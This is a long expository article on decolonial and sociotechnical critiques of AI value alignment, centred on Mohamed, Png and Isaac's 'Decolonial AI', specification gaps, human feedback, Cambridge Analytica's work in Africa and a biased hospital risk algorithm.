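# Decolonial and sociotechnical critiques of value alignment by DeepMind researchers

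## DeepMind, value alignment and the sociotechnical view

Value alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values. It involves choosing the values and getting the system to follow them. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, has employed people who work on each of these tasks and who disagree about how the two fit together. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), written by two DeepMind researchers and a doctoral student at Oxford, challenged the usual way of dividing the work. It argued that AI carries forward patterns of power that colonial rule left behind, and that alignment researchers therefore have to ask whose values they build in and who gets hurt. Some colleagues at DeepMind instead looked for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept, while others worked on the engineering problem of getting a machine to do what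 anybody wants at all.

### The laboratory and the people

DeepMind began in 2010 with the aim of building general AI. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later recalled that many people thought the idea far-fetched at the time (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google bought the company in 2014. Most of the argument about value alignment took shape between 2018 and 2022, when DeepMind was a research laboratory under Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the public knew it mainly for the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. In April 2023 Google merged it with the Brain team from Google Research and named the combined group Google DeepMind.

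DeepMind set up an ethics unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave the unit two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. They wrote that technology "is not value neutral", and they praised Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms as an example of the field they were joining. According to Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee*, the unit began with about eight employees and six unpaid outside fellows, including the economist Jeffrey Sachs and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the dangers of superintelligent machines. DeepMind planned to expand the staff to 25 within a year.

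DeepMind already had a technical safety team. DeepMind (2017) described the team's job as developing practical ways to make sure that people can depend on future systems and keep them under meaningful human control. So the laboratory had a group on each side of a division across the field at the time. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes the two sides as an "AI safety" camp, which worried about a future superintelligence going rogue, and an "AI ethics" camp, which worried about present harms such as biased facial recognition.

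Shakir Mohamed, the first author of the decolonial paper, is a machine-learning scientist by training. He grew up in South Africa, joined DeepMind in 2013 and did early research there on generative models, which produce new images, text or other data. In 2017 he co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, which builds up machine-learning research across Africa. TIME's *Shakir Mohamed* reports that he explains his interests with a case from Peru, where scientists used new techniques to forecast El Niño in 1998. The fishing industry often misread or ignored the forecasts, partly because the scientists did not know how to talk to fishermen. He is now a Director for Research at Google DeepMind, according to the Royal Society's *Shakir Mohamed*.

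William Isaac came to DeepMind's ethics team from political science, having earned his doctorate at Michigan State University and advised the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. GovAI's *William Isaac* lists him as a senior research scientist on the team, working on fairness and the governance of AI. Marie-Therese Png had been an intern on the same team and an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, as VentureBeat reported when the paper appeared. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Marie-Therese Png* lists her as a doctoral student there since October 2018, researching the AI industry's supply chains. She is also an affiliate of the research institute Data & Society, whose *Marie-Therese Png* describes her part in building coalitions on technology and resource justice in countries from Taiwan to Chile.

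Before joining DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel taught political theory as a fellow of St John's College, Oxford, and did crisis work for the United Nations Development Programme in Sudan and Lebanon, according to a 2026 Guardian profile excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. He joined in 2017 and was still there when the profile came out. Laura Weidinger was at DeepMind by 2021, when she, Gabriel and four colleagues wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how systems that produce text can go wrong. She later wrote about how to classify and test for the harms of language models.

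That last collaboration suggests that the researchers were not divided into separate camps. Mohamed and colleagues thank both Gabriel and Weidinger in their acknowledgements, and add that the opinions in the paper are their own and not necessarily those of their organisations. The disagreements are between individuals who read one another's work and sometimes wrote together, and none of them spoke for DeepMind.

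### Values, language models and human feedback

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace concern about alignment back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. That purpose depends on who "we" are. They observe that most technical researchers imagine one person and one machine. They contrast this with social value alignment, which means aligning a system with principles that the people it affects can endorse, and not only with its operator's wishes. Kenton and colleagues raise the same difficulty before turning to technical matters. They define the problem as creating an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants, and then ask whether that human should be an individual, a group,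 a company, a country or everybody.

The systems at issue learn from data instead of following rules that engineers write for the task. Engineers choose a mathematical measure of success, called the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until the model does well by that measure. A language model is trained in this way to predict the next word in a text. The large language models of 2021 contained hundreds of billions of these numbers, and their developers trained them on text from across the web. Predicting the next word well is so hard that a model that can do it can also answer questions, write summaries and hold a conversation. But the model may also say things its developers don't want, because what somebody on the internet would be likely to write next may be false or abusive.

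Developers steer such a model with human feedback. They hire people, usually called raters or labellers, to compare two of the system's outputs at a time and pick the better one. They use many of these choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to score outputs by how likely raters are to prefer them. Then they train the original system by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly, so people do not have to judge every attempt. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from several hundred comparisons between pairs of short videos. The method is useful here because most people can recognise a backflip, but very few could perform one or define one in equations.

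Who the raters are may matter a great deal when they judge an answer about religion or a joke in dialect, though it hardly matters when they judge a backflip. If seven raters in ten prefer one answer, the reward model gives that answer the higher score and training pushes the system towards it. The three who disagreed have little effect on the result. Human feedback trains a system to follow preferences, and whoever recruits the raters and writes their instructions has already partly chosen the values.

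### What the designer wants and what the system does

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and other safety researchers at DeepMind sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. The organisers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop describe specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring and controlling it before and during operation. Questions of values arise in specification, which the DeepMind researchers divide further. The ideal specification is what the designers want the system to do. The design specification is what they actually build into it, such as a written objective. The revealed specification is what the system's behaviour shows it to be doing.

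Rudner and Toner illustrate the distinction with staff training. The managers of a large organisation want their employees to understand a topic better (the ideal specification), so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year (the design specification). The employees attend the session but mostly ignore it (the revealed specification). They have obeyed the rule, so the fault lies in how the managers turned their wish into a rule. A machine-learning system that pursues a badly chosen objective fails in the same way.

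Authors use the terms slightly differently. For Kenton and colleagues, misspecification is a mistake by the designer, a gap between the ideal and the design. Mohamed and colleagues describe a mismatch between the ideal and the revealed specification. This is broader because it also covers a system that behaves in unintended ways even though its designers wrote down the right objective.

Amazon trained a recruitment model to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had hired in the past. The model learned to mark down résumés that contained words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner diagnose this as misspecification, because the company wanted strong candidates but built a system to find candidates like those it had already hired. Mohamed and colleagues cite the same tool, but list it among systems that extend the subordination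 of one social group by another, alongside face recognition that fails to detect Black faces and airport scanners that flag transgender passengers. The two readings are compatible, but the first leads investigators to look for a better objective, while the second also leads them to ask why the company's past hires were mostly men and who was in a position to notice or object.

Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a perfectly specified system, one whose objective matches its designer's wishes exactly, can still cause harm, because the designer may be malicious or may not care. Mohamed and colleagues make a related distinction between technical safety, or whether a system does what its designers intend, and social safety, or whether its use harms people, and whom. They criticize early AI guidelines, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, for failing to separate the two.

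### Drawing the boundary of the system

"Sociotechnical" is a term from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other, and it describes a system made up of people and institutions as well as machines. The account that most directly concerns machine learning is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019). They criticised their own research community, which tries to build fairness into algorithms by defining it mathematically. Their central claim is that fairness and justice are properties of social systems such as courts and labour markets. Software is only one part of such a system, so calling it fair by itself is a category error.

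They describe five traps that follow from this error. One, the Framing Trap, is modelling only part of the system that is meant to be fair. Their example is the risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. The software estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court hearing. Its designers may guarantee that if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below a certain percentage. But in most places the score is only a recommendation to a judge, and judges may defer to it, ignore it or depart from it in biased ways.

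Suppose the software recommends release for 60 of 100 Black defendants and 60 of 100 white defendants. A judge follows its recommendations except in ten cases, where she detains Black defendants it rated as low risk. The release rate is now 50 per cent for Black defendants and 60 per cent for white defendants. The guarantee still holds for the software's scores, but it did not protect the ten people she detained. Selbst and colleagues argue that the designers would have to model the judge's decisions too before they could say anything reliable about the fairness of the outcome.

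This is a strong argument against inferring that a court is fair because a score is fair, but it leaves open how wide the boundary should be. The judge's decision depends on the police who made the arrest and the legislature that wrote the bail law, and no model will include every such influence. Selbst and colleagues also accept that a wider boundary has a drawback, since a tool designed for one court may not work in another, and programmers learn early to value code they can reuse anywhere.

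Researchers on language models also have to choose which harms to include. Kenton and colleagues focus on those that arise directly from a designer's mistake. They leave out, among other things, malicious use, benefits that go mostly to people in wealthy countries, models that work less well for speakers of some languages and dialects, and the risk that an attempt to make a model's language more ethical will rest on mistaken or illegitimate value judgements. They call these issues important and regard their own work as complementary. A sociotechnical critic would reply that the omitted issues are the ones most people affected by a model will encounter, and that a laboratory that studies them separately may find out too late that they matter to the design.

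Mohamed and colleagues hold that AI inherits unequal relations of power from colonial history, so anyone who wants to align a system must ask from the start whose values it will carry and whom it may harm. Gabriel holds that people will go on disagreeing about values, and that the task is to find principles for AI that they can all still accept as fair. The technical safety researchers begin with the difficulty of getting a system even to try to do what a person wants, since well-chosen values do not help if the system does not follow them. The three positions differ on whether one set of principles could serve the whole world or whether AI should answer to many moral traditions. They also differ on who should choose the values and whether consulting people gives them any power over the result. Other disagreements are about how much it should matter if making a language model safer harms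 some groups, and whether a safety test should examine what a model produces or what happens to people once it is in use.

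## How the 2020 decolonial paper explains the harms of AI

In a blog essay on decolonising artificial intelligence in October 2018, two years before he co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed was unsure whether "decolonise" was a useful word for his field. AI researchers liked to think of their subject as global, he wrote, but it belonged to a few places and a few people, and sooner or later somebody would call for its decolonisation. He could see why, because researchers sometimes relied on inherited values they had never questioned and assumed that everyone needed and welcomed their work. He thought decolonisation might be irrelevant to building AI that serves people, or it might be the habit of self-criticism that AI designers needed.

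Mohamed drew on the South African education scholar Jonathan Jansen to describe three views of what decolonising knowledge could mean. Scholars may stop treating Europe, or the West, as the point of reference. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o did so when he rejected English as the unquestioned language of teaching, and technologists might do so by working on the problems of their own regions instead of Silicon Valley's. Scholars may instead keep the knowledge they have and add other histories and methods alongside it. Or they may question settled knowledge by asking where it came from, whose interests it serves and whom it silences. Mohamed thought this questioning was the most relevant to AI research. But researchers were already doing it under headings such as fairness, transparency and safety, so he saw that a new name for the work might add nothing.

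He had other reasons for caution. Some people used the word "decolonisation" as an empty symbol or to mark out an enemy, and he feared that talking about it would delay the harder work of changing institutions. He asked for simpler language. He proposed measures his field had already begun to take, such as open-source software, open data and free access to publications.

Mohamed and colleagues keep the three views in the 2020 paper and call them decentring, additive-inclusive and engagement. They also respond to the worry that the word adds nothing, arguing that most theories of power in AI leave out history and that an account of power is incomplete if it ignores colonial rule. Whether they are right depends on what this history explains in particular cases that bias or exploitation alone would not.

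### What outlasts colonial rule

Colonial rulers took territory, exploited its land and its people's labour, and directly controlled their social institutions. "Coloniality" means the patterns of power that survived after the rulers left. The term comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who saw this power as control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and people's sense of themselves. The philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres puts more emphasis on hierarchy, defining coloniality as the reproduction of hierarchies of race, gender and geopolitics that colonisers invented or adopted as tools of control.

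Members of the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, gave an everyday example of coloniality when they read Mohamed and colleagues in March 2024. Colonial history made English the most common second language and the main language of science. Reviewers often take poor grammar as a sign of poor science, so they may reject valuable work by researchers who mostly use another language. This can happen even if no reviewer holds colonial opinions, so it helps to have a term separate from "colonialism".

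Decolonisation has two meanings. Territorial decolonisation is the formal end of colonial relations, as when a country becomes independent. Structural decolonisation is the attempt to undo what remains of colonialism in economics, language, culture and thought, and it includes asking how certain values and kinds of knowledge came to count as legitimate. Mohamed and colleagues say they are concerned with the structural kind.

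"Decolonial AI" uses the terms metropole and periphery to describe where power lies. A metropole is a centre of power, and its periphery consists of the places or people that depend on it and contest its authority. The terms are used in dependency theory, a school of economic thought that ties the poverty of some countries, and their reliance on richer ones, to colonial history. The paper applies them to states and also to technology corporations, whose periphery is consumers and civil society. A periphery can therefore exist inside a rich country.

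Other scholars had already applied coloniality to digital technology. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies turn human relations into a commodity by capturing them as data, which recreates a colonising form of power. Paola Ricaurte argues that people who treat data as the proper way to know the world impose particular ways of being, thinking and feeling on everybody else, and deny that there are alternatives. *Decolonial AI* takes from this work on "data colonialism" the idea that data are a raw material, and that digital spaces are territories from which companies extract it. Its own term, "algorithmic coloniality", emphasises how algorithms operating across societies allocate resources, influence behaviour and feed existing discrimination. The term also covers labour markets and international politics, because the paper treats AI as both technical artefacts and the networks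 and institutions behind them.

The theory of data colonialism is in tension with the 2018 essay. If taking data is itself exploitative, the open data that Mohamed recommended as a protection may mostly help companies with enough computing power to use it.

### Three forms of harm at five sites

Mohamed and colleagues divide algorithmic coloniality into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. They illustrate these with five "sites", their term for kinds of cases in which a present inequality has a colonial history.

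Algorithmic oppression extends the unjust subordination of one group by another through automated systems, and it occurs where officials use algorithms to help make decisions. Predictive policing is one example, on which Isaac had co-written earlier work. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. Police patrol one heavily and record 40 of its offences, but record only 10 in the other. A model trained on these records will estimate that the heavily patrolled district has four times as much drug crime. If the police then use this estimate to send more patrols there, the next month's records will seem to confirm it.

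An engineer who calls this bias will try to correct the records for the number of patrols. But in Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, Png asks how anyone can put the effect of predictive policing on African Americans in context without the history of slavery, and of later policies that built on the lower value slavery set on some lives. This history helps explain why the patrols were in one district to begin with. It also explains why residents might object to a corrected model, since they may not want the same police force to predict crime on their streets more accurately. Png and her co-authors add that the framework allows comparison with systems elsewhere, such as New Delhi's predictive policing and Kenya's biometric identity scheme, where North American ideas of race and harm may not fit.

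Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the industries around AI take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. The authors' first example is ghost work, a term they take from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri for the work of labelling the data that AI systems learn from. Ghost workers find jobs through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or with companies that specialise in annotation. The authors acknowledge that the work can be flexible and help an economy develop. But it pays very little, and employers show little concern for working conditions.

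Mohamed and colleagues use colonial history to explain why companies can get this work done cheaply in some countries, though an economist could describe the outsourcing itself without any history. They cite research linking colonial history to economic inequality today and to how countries now regulate labour and enforce the rules, and they observe that many ghost workers live in formerly colonised countries. I think this is their best use of history because it rests on claims that economists can check. But it doesn't explain everything they put under the heading, such as some companies' use of prisoners to label data, which a company can do in a country with no colonial past.

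Exploitation also occurs through beta-testing, in which developers try an early version of a system on real users to find its faults. Some organisations test abroad because the host country has few safeguards, or because the test would be illegal at home. Research ethicists call this "ethics dumping". They use "ethics shirking" for a company's failure to do more than the law demands to protect people from harm. The paper cites medical precedents. British colonies served as laboratories for new medical practices, and American doctors of the nineteenth century experimented on enslaved Black women. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched African American men with syphilis until they died, though it had told them to come for treatment. The modern cases include the data company Palantir, which tried out predictive algorithms with the New Orleans police without public approval,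 and a New Zealand government programme that used predictions to guide child welfare interventions and initially targeted Māori.

"Decolonial AI" describes a historic continuity from gynaecology to Tuskegee to predictive policing. "Resemblance" would be a safer word. Different institutions ran these experiments for different reasons, but in each case people with little power bore the risk of something they had not agreed to. An ethics committee could object to that without knowing any history, but knowing it would let the committee ask, before a trial begins, whether the proposed subjects are people whom earlier experimenters also found convenient. This is the "foresight" in the paper's subtitle, and it does not require an unbroken causal chain between the cases.

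Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in the hands of a few at the expense of the majority. It occurs, for example, in how rules for AI are made. "Decolonial AI" cites a 2019 review of ethics guidelines which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate. At the G20 summit that year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their interests represented in it.

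Dependency theory gives a reason to think that including more countries in negotiations would not be enough to make them fair, because a country that has to import its AI has little leverage even when it takes part. The paper quotes a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will become economically dependent on whichever of China and the United States supplies most of their AI software, and will have to negotiate with it. The Osaka case is mixed evidence for this. Three large countries judged that the declaration did not serve them and were able to refuse it, but smaller countries may find refusal harder.

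The last site is international development, where governments, charities and companies offer AI as a solution to poverty or poor health. The danger is paternalism. Data & Society's *Tech Colonialism Today* describes a colonial version, in which outsiders offer solutions for the good of colonised people but do not accept those people as legitimate participants in developing them. The Data Ethics Club, discussing the paper by Mohamed and colleagues, gave the example of mobile payments in Africa, which have spread together with short-term, unsecured loans. A decolonial critic would object to the terms of the loans, as any critic of predatory lending would, but would also ask who owns the payment network and whether the borrowers had any say in its design.

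### The authors' restatement in 2021

Mohamed, Isaac and Png returned to the three forms in "Decolonizing AI", their response to Acemoglu (2021) in a Boston Review forum on the economics of AI. In *Redesigning AI*, Acemoglu had called for a change of direction so that people would share the prosperity AI creates. They agreed with this aim but doubted that economic productivity was the right measure of prosperity, and wanted to include dignity, wider rights and new kinds of political community. They also called for outside audits and better documentation, and warned that companies might relabel ordinary data annotation as "participation".

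They later changed the categories slightly, writing that oppression appears when a system is in use, while exploitation and dispossession arise during research and design. But they also gave content moderation that flags queer slang as toxic as an example of dispossession, though the 2020 paper had listed it under oppression and the harm occurs while the system is running. The 2020 paper similarly treats the New Zealand welfare programme as both a decision system and a beta test. The three categories are more useful as prompts for an investigator than as a classification, since one system can cause all three harms at once.

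### Did Cambridge Analytica test its tools in Africa?

The paper's best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that became notorious in March 2018 for its use of Facebook data. Mohamed and colleagues write that it chose to beta-test and develop algorithmic tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. They say it picked these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. The timing cannot be right for Kenya, which voted in August 2017, after both Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and Donald Trump's election that November.

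Nigeria voted before both, in March 2015, but by then Cambridge Analytica had already built its best-known tool, using data on Americans. Phillips gives the chronology in *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission and based on allegations that the company never contested. Cambridge Analytica was created in December 2013 as part of a British group called SCL. In June 2014 SCL agreed with a company owned by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, to profile voters in 11 American states. That summer Kogan's Facebook app collected paid volunteers' survey answers and the public pages they had "liked". He used these to train an algorithm that predicted personality traits from likes alone, which let him also score the volunteers' friends, who had not taken the survey. The partners then matched the scores to voter records. In all, they took data from some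 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. A further agreement in January 2015 covered the other 39 states.

In Nigeria, Cambridge Analytica used two cruder methods that don't require an algorithm. A wealthy Nigerian hired the firm to help with President Goodluck Jonathan's unsuccessful re-election campaign, according to The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica*. The firm worked with an Israeli intelligence company to obtain hacked medical and financial information about Jonathan's opponent, Muhammadu Buhari. It also promoted a graphic video suggesting that Buhari would support the terrorist group Boko Haram.

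Some writers place the field test earlier, in the Kenyan election of 2013. One example is African Arguments' *Corporate weaponization of social media platforms threatens democracy* (2020), which draws on a book by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola that Mohamed and his co-authors also cite. The date fits better, and consultants certainly worked on that election. Bright (2017), in *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya*, reports for the BBC that they combined online data with 47,000 on-the-ground interviews and built a strategy around voters' need for jobs and fear of tribal violence. But African Arguments says Cambridge Analytica was incorporated on 31 December 2013, two months before the election, when Kenyans had in fact voted that March. The firm did not exist until nine months after the vote, so the consultants must have been working for SCL.

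SCL was not yet much of a data company. Christopher Wylie, who became its research director in June 2013 and later gave evidence against it, told British MPs that it had no data assets before he joined (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). The 2013 campaign was not a trial of the Facebook profiling that made Cambridge Analytica famous, though it may have taught SCL a good deal about frightening voters.

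By 2017 the firm was working in Kenya, with a reputation from its American campaigns. A spokesperson told Bright that it was not compiling profiles of individual Kenyans, and that harvesting data on the scale of recent American campaigns was not possible there. The firm had good reason to play down its activities, but other evidence supports its account. Most Kenyans were not on Facebook, and The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa* describes a test by researchers who set up several Facebook profiles before the election to see whether different voters received different messages. All the profiles received the same attacks on the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga.

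The evidence for the British part of the story is also weak. Charles Kriel, an adviser to Parliament on disinformation, told legislators in Trinidad and Tobago that their country had been the guinea pig for the Brexit referendum, which was itself a test run for the American election, according to Stabroek News' *Cambridge Analytica used Trinidad as guinea pig before Brexit, US elections* (2019). The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. ICO (2020) found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. The personal data it bought was mainly about American voters, and it built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools. Some of its staff worried about its leaders' public claims about its influence.

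The beta-testing claim holds only as a history of tactics. SCL worked mainly in developing countries before it turned to the United States, and Wylie (2018), in *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that the firm used machine learning to move its disinformation methods from Africa and Asia into American politics. He called it the face of colonialism in the twenty-first century because it took advantage of countries whose civic institutions were still developing. SCL practised manipulation in poorer countries, but it built its data tools on Americans and then went back to Kenya as the company that had worked for Trump, so the term "beta-testing" reverses the direction in which the technology moved.

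The claim about weak laws is also partly right. Kenya had no specific data protection law in 2017, and its president signed one in 2019. This made the firm's work easier, but it is hard to show that the firm went there for that reason, because the governing party was reportedly paying it $6 million. The firm's work in the Caribbean is a better example of ethics dumping. Wylie told senators that the firm hired a partner to try to obtain live records of voters' web browsing from internet providers there, without the voters' knowledge or consent. In evidence to the House of Commons of Canada, he named the country as Trinidad.

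Mohamed and colleagues also ask why such conduct attracted international attention only once it affected Western democracies. *African Elections as a Testing Ground*, a 2019 study of four newspapers summarised in The Conversation, supports their point about the timing. It found 31 articles about the firm's work in Nigeria, all published after the Western exposés of March 2018. The Kenyan papers printed 74, including 17 before the exposés. Even this earlier coverage began only in May 2017, because Kenyan journalists had heard of the firm through the Trump and Brexit campaigns.

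### Is "decolonisation" the right word?

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life, and is not a metaphor for other things people want to do to improve their societies and schools. The word loses its meaning if it covers every demand for justice. Mohamed quoted them in his 2018 essay and called their point an important clarification.

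The distinction between territorial and structural decolonisation is the 2020 paper's best defence. Quijano and Maldonado-Torres were writing about the coloniality of knowledge years before Tuck and Yang objected, so the structural sense of the word was not a loose new use invented for technologists. But the objection is also about what people must give up. Present owners lose something when they return land, whereas a company can announce that it is decolonising its research culture and keep everything it owns. Png seems to have recognised this problem. She told Engadget that decolonising AI would mean dismantling technology that deepens inequality, and "a proper ceding of power". That would involve giving up much more than the 2020 paper's tactics require of any particular company.

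In *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, Adams (2021) asks a more basic question, whether AI can be decolonized at all, and cites Mohamed's essay, the 2020 paper and Tuck and Yang. She also cites work on intelligence testing under colonial rule and segregation, including a 1916 report on giving the Binet-Simon test, an early intelligence test, to Black children, and *African Intelligence* (1943) by the South African psychologist Simon Biesheuvel. That history suggests one reason to doubt that AI can be decolonized. If psychologists developed the measurement of intelligence partly by ranking races, then a field that aims to build intelligence may have inherited that ranking, and fairer data would not remove it.

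A belief about which abilities count as intelligence can shape a laboratory's research goals and so decide what it builds. An engineer could still fairly object that the software itself doesn't depend on such beliefs, since a translation program would work just as well whatever psychologists believed in 1916, and even if nobody called it intelligent. When Engadget asked whether decolonised AI would mean putting a non-Western philosophy of fairness into an algorithm, or writing code in Arabic, Png was unsure and said that decolonising the existing world was more pressing.

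### Does coloniality explain too much?

The theory's breadth can make it hard to test. The Data Ethics Club's readers of Mohamed and colleagues found that its breadth made it difficult to narrow down to specific applications, though they also thought it encouraged people to look beyond a system's accuracy. For example, Mohamed and colleagues suggest placing cases of algorithmic oppression, such as Amazon's recruitment model that was biased against women, in the history of racial capitalism, class inequality and patriarchy, which they trace to colonial rule. But men also kept women out of paid professions in countries that never had an empire. If coloniality accounts for harm to Nigerians, African Americans and women applying for jobs in Seattle, it is not clear what sort of harm would count against the theory.

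A defender can say that the paper offers a "lens" for noticing problems early, and that a lens can't be true or false. The paper also recommends using it alongside other critical theories. But the same authors go further in Boston Review, where they write that the documented harms of AI result from long mistreatment and weak legal protection "rooted in the colonial project", not from chance. This causal claim needs evidence in each case. They have some for labour standards, and the link from slavery to American policing is strong. For the recruitment model, they show little more than that women were at a disadvantage. A simple test for any new case is whether the colonial history would lead an investigator to a cause or remedy she would otherwise have missed.

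Mohamed and colleagues also concede that the language of metropole and periphery, used carelessly, reduces people's lives to crude binaries such as North and South or the powerful and the oppressed. They warn against grand narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. To avoid these problems, they suggest economic analysis, psychology in the tradition of Frantz Fanon, and the literary critic Edward Said's "contrapuntal" method of reading the histories of coloniser and colonised together.

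Kenya shows why the paper needed to warn against a simple division into metropole and periphery. That division would put President Uhuru Kenyatta on the same side as the voters whose fears his consultants had surveyed. Kenyatta's party hired Cambridge Analytica in 2017, and Odinga's coalition hired an American data firm, according to The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*. Kenyan politicians already knew how to scaremonger by then. In 2007, Odinga's rivals handed out flyers showing his head on the body of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, according to The Conversation. When Kenyatta ran in 2013, he was under indictment by the International Criminal Court, in a case that ended the following year for lack of evidence. His foreign consultants presented the charges to voters as neocolonialism, according to African Arguments, although the consultants were British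 and Kenya had been a British colony.

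## What the decolonial paper asks of alignment research

The 2020 paper discusses alignment directly in only a few places. Near the beginning, Mohamed and colleagues criticise the Asilomar principles. Later they give AI safety a five-sentence paragraph, and in the conclusion they list value alignment among the technical fields that need new research. Most of what they want from alignment researchers is implicit in their examples and in the three tactics they recommend to the whole field.

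The paper's paragraph on safety describes value alignment as bringing the values a system has implicitly learned into line with those of its users. The problem arises when the ideal and revealed specifications differ. The paper then asks whose values and goals the ideal represents, and who has the power to write it. Citing Gabriel, it mentions utilitarian, Kantian and volitional answers, which appeal respectively to overall welfare, duty and people's will. It adds that researchers should discuss social safety together with technical safety. It doesn't choose among the answers or say who should write the ideal. It also gives no example, although the preceding paragraph, on fairness, points to particular mathematical methods.

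The question matters because anyone who talks of closing "the gap" assumes there is only one ideal. Suppose a hospital's finance director wants software that finds the patients who will cost the most, and its nurses want software that finds the sickest. A program that does exactly what the director wants may fail the nurses, and improving it for one may make it worse for the other.

### The charge against Asilomar

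The Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. Mohamed and colleagues compare them with older codes of research ethics, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed abuses of people in experiments. Those codes led to three minimum standards: respect for persons, beneficence, and justice, which requires researchers to spread the risks of their work across society. They criticize the Asilomar principles for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI while overlooking that conflict zones in developing countries are exposed to such risks first. They also say the principles did not address whose values AI would represent, or how unequally its benefits and risks would be distributed.

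The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are better than this suggests. Of the 23 principles, one concerns autonomous weapons and five concern longer-term issues. The second calls for research on what set of values AI should be aligned with. Under others, AI should be compatible with cultural diversity and benefit as many people as possible, and under the last, superintelligence should be developed only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". In February 2017, the institute also asked how AI could be aligned with everyone in the world at once, and how people might agree on human values (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

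A narrower version of the charge is still fair. The safety principle requires AI systems to be safe and secure but doesn't specify for whom. Several principles call for distributing the benefits of AI, but none requires distributing the risks, which the research codes did require. Another states that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, without specifying which humans. The selection process may help explain these omissions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers surveyed the attendees and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. People who weren't there had no vote, and a principle that asked some participants to give up power would probably have struggled to reach that threshold.

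### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Mohamed and colleagues show how values enter a system through a technical choice, using the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to rank patients by predicted risk. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

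Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this software's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' 3.8. The software did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

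The algorithm predicted costs well. Black patients in the top 5 per cent of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and white patients $34,059. A designer who checked only costs would have seen little sign of bias. To measure the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the software automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

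Mohamed and colleagues write, imprecisely, that the algorithm rejected African American patients at a higher rate than white patients. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 19.2 per cent of the people who enrolled. That share was still much smaller than their illnesses warranted, and the bias appears only when equally sick patients are compared.

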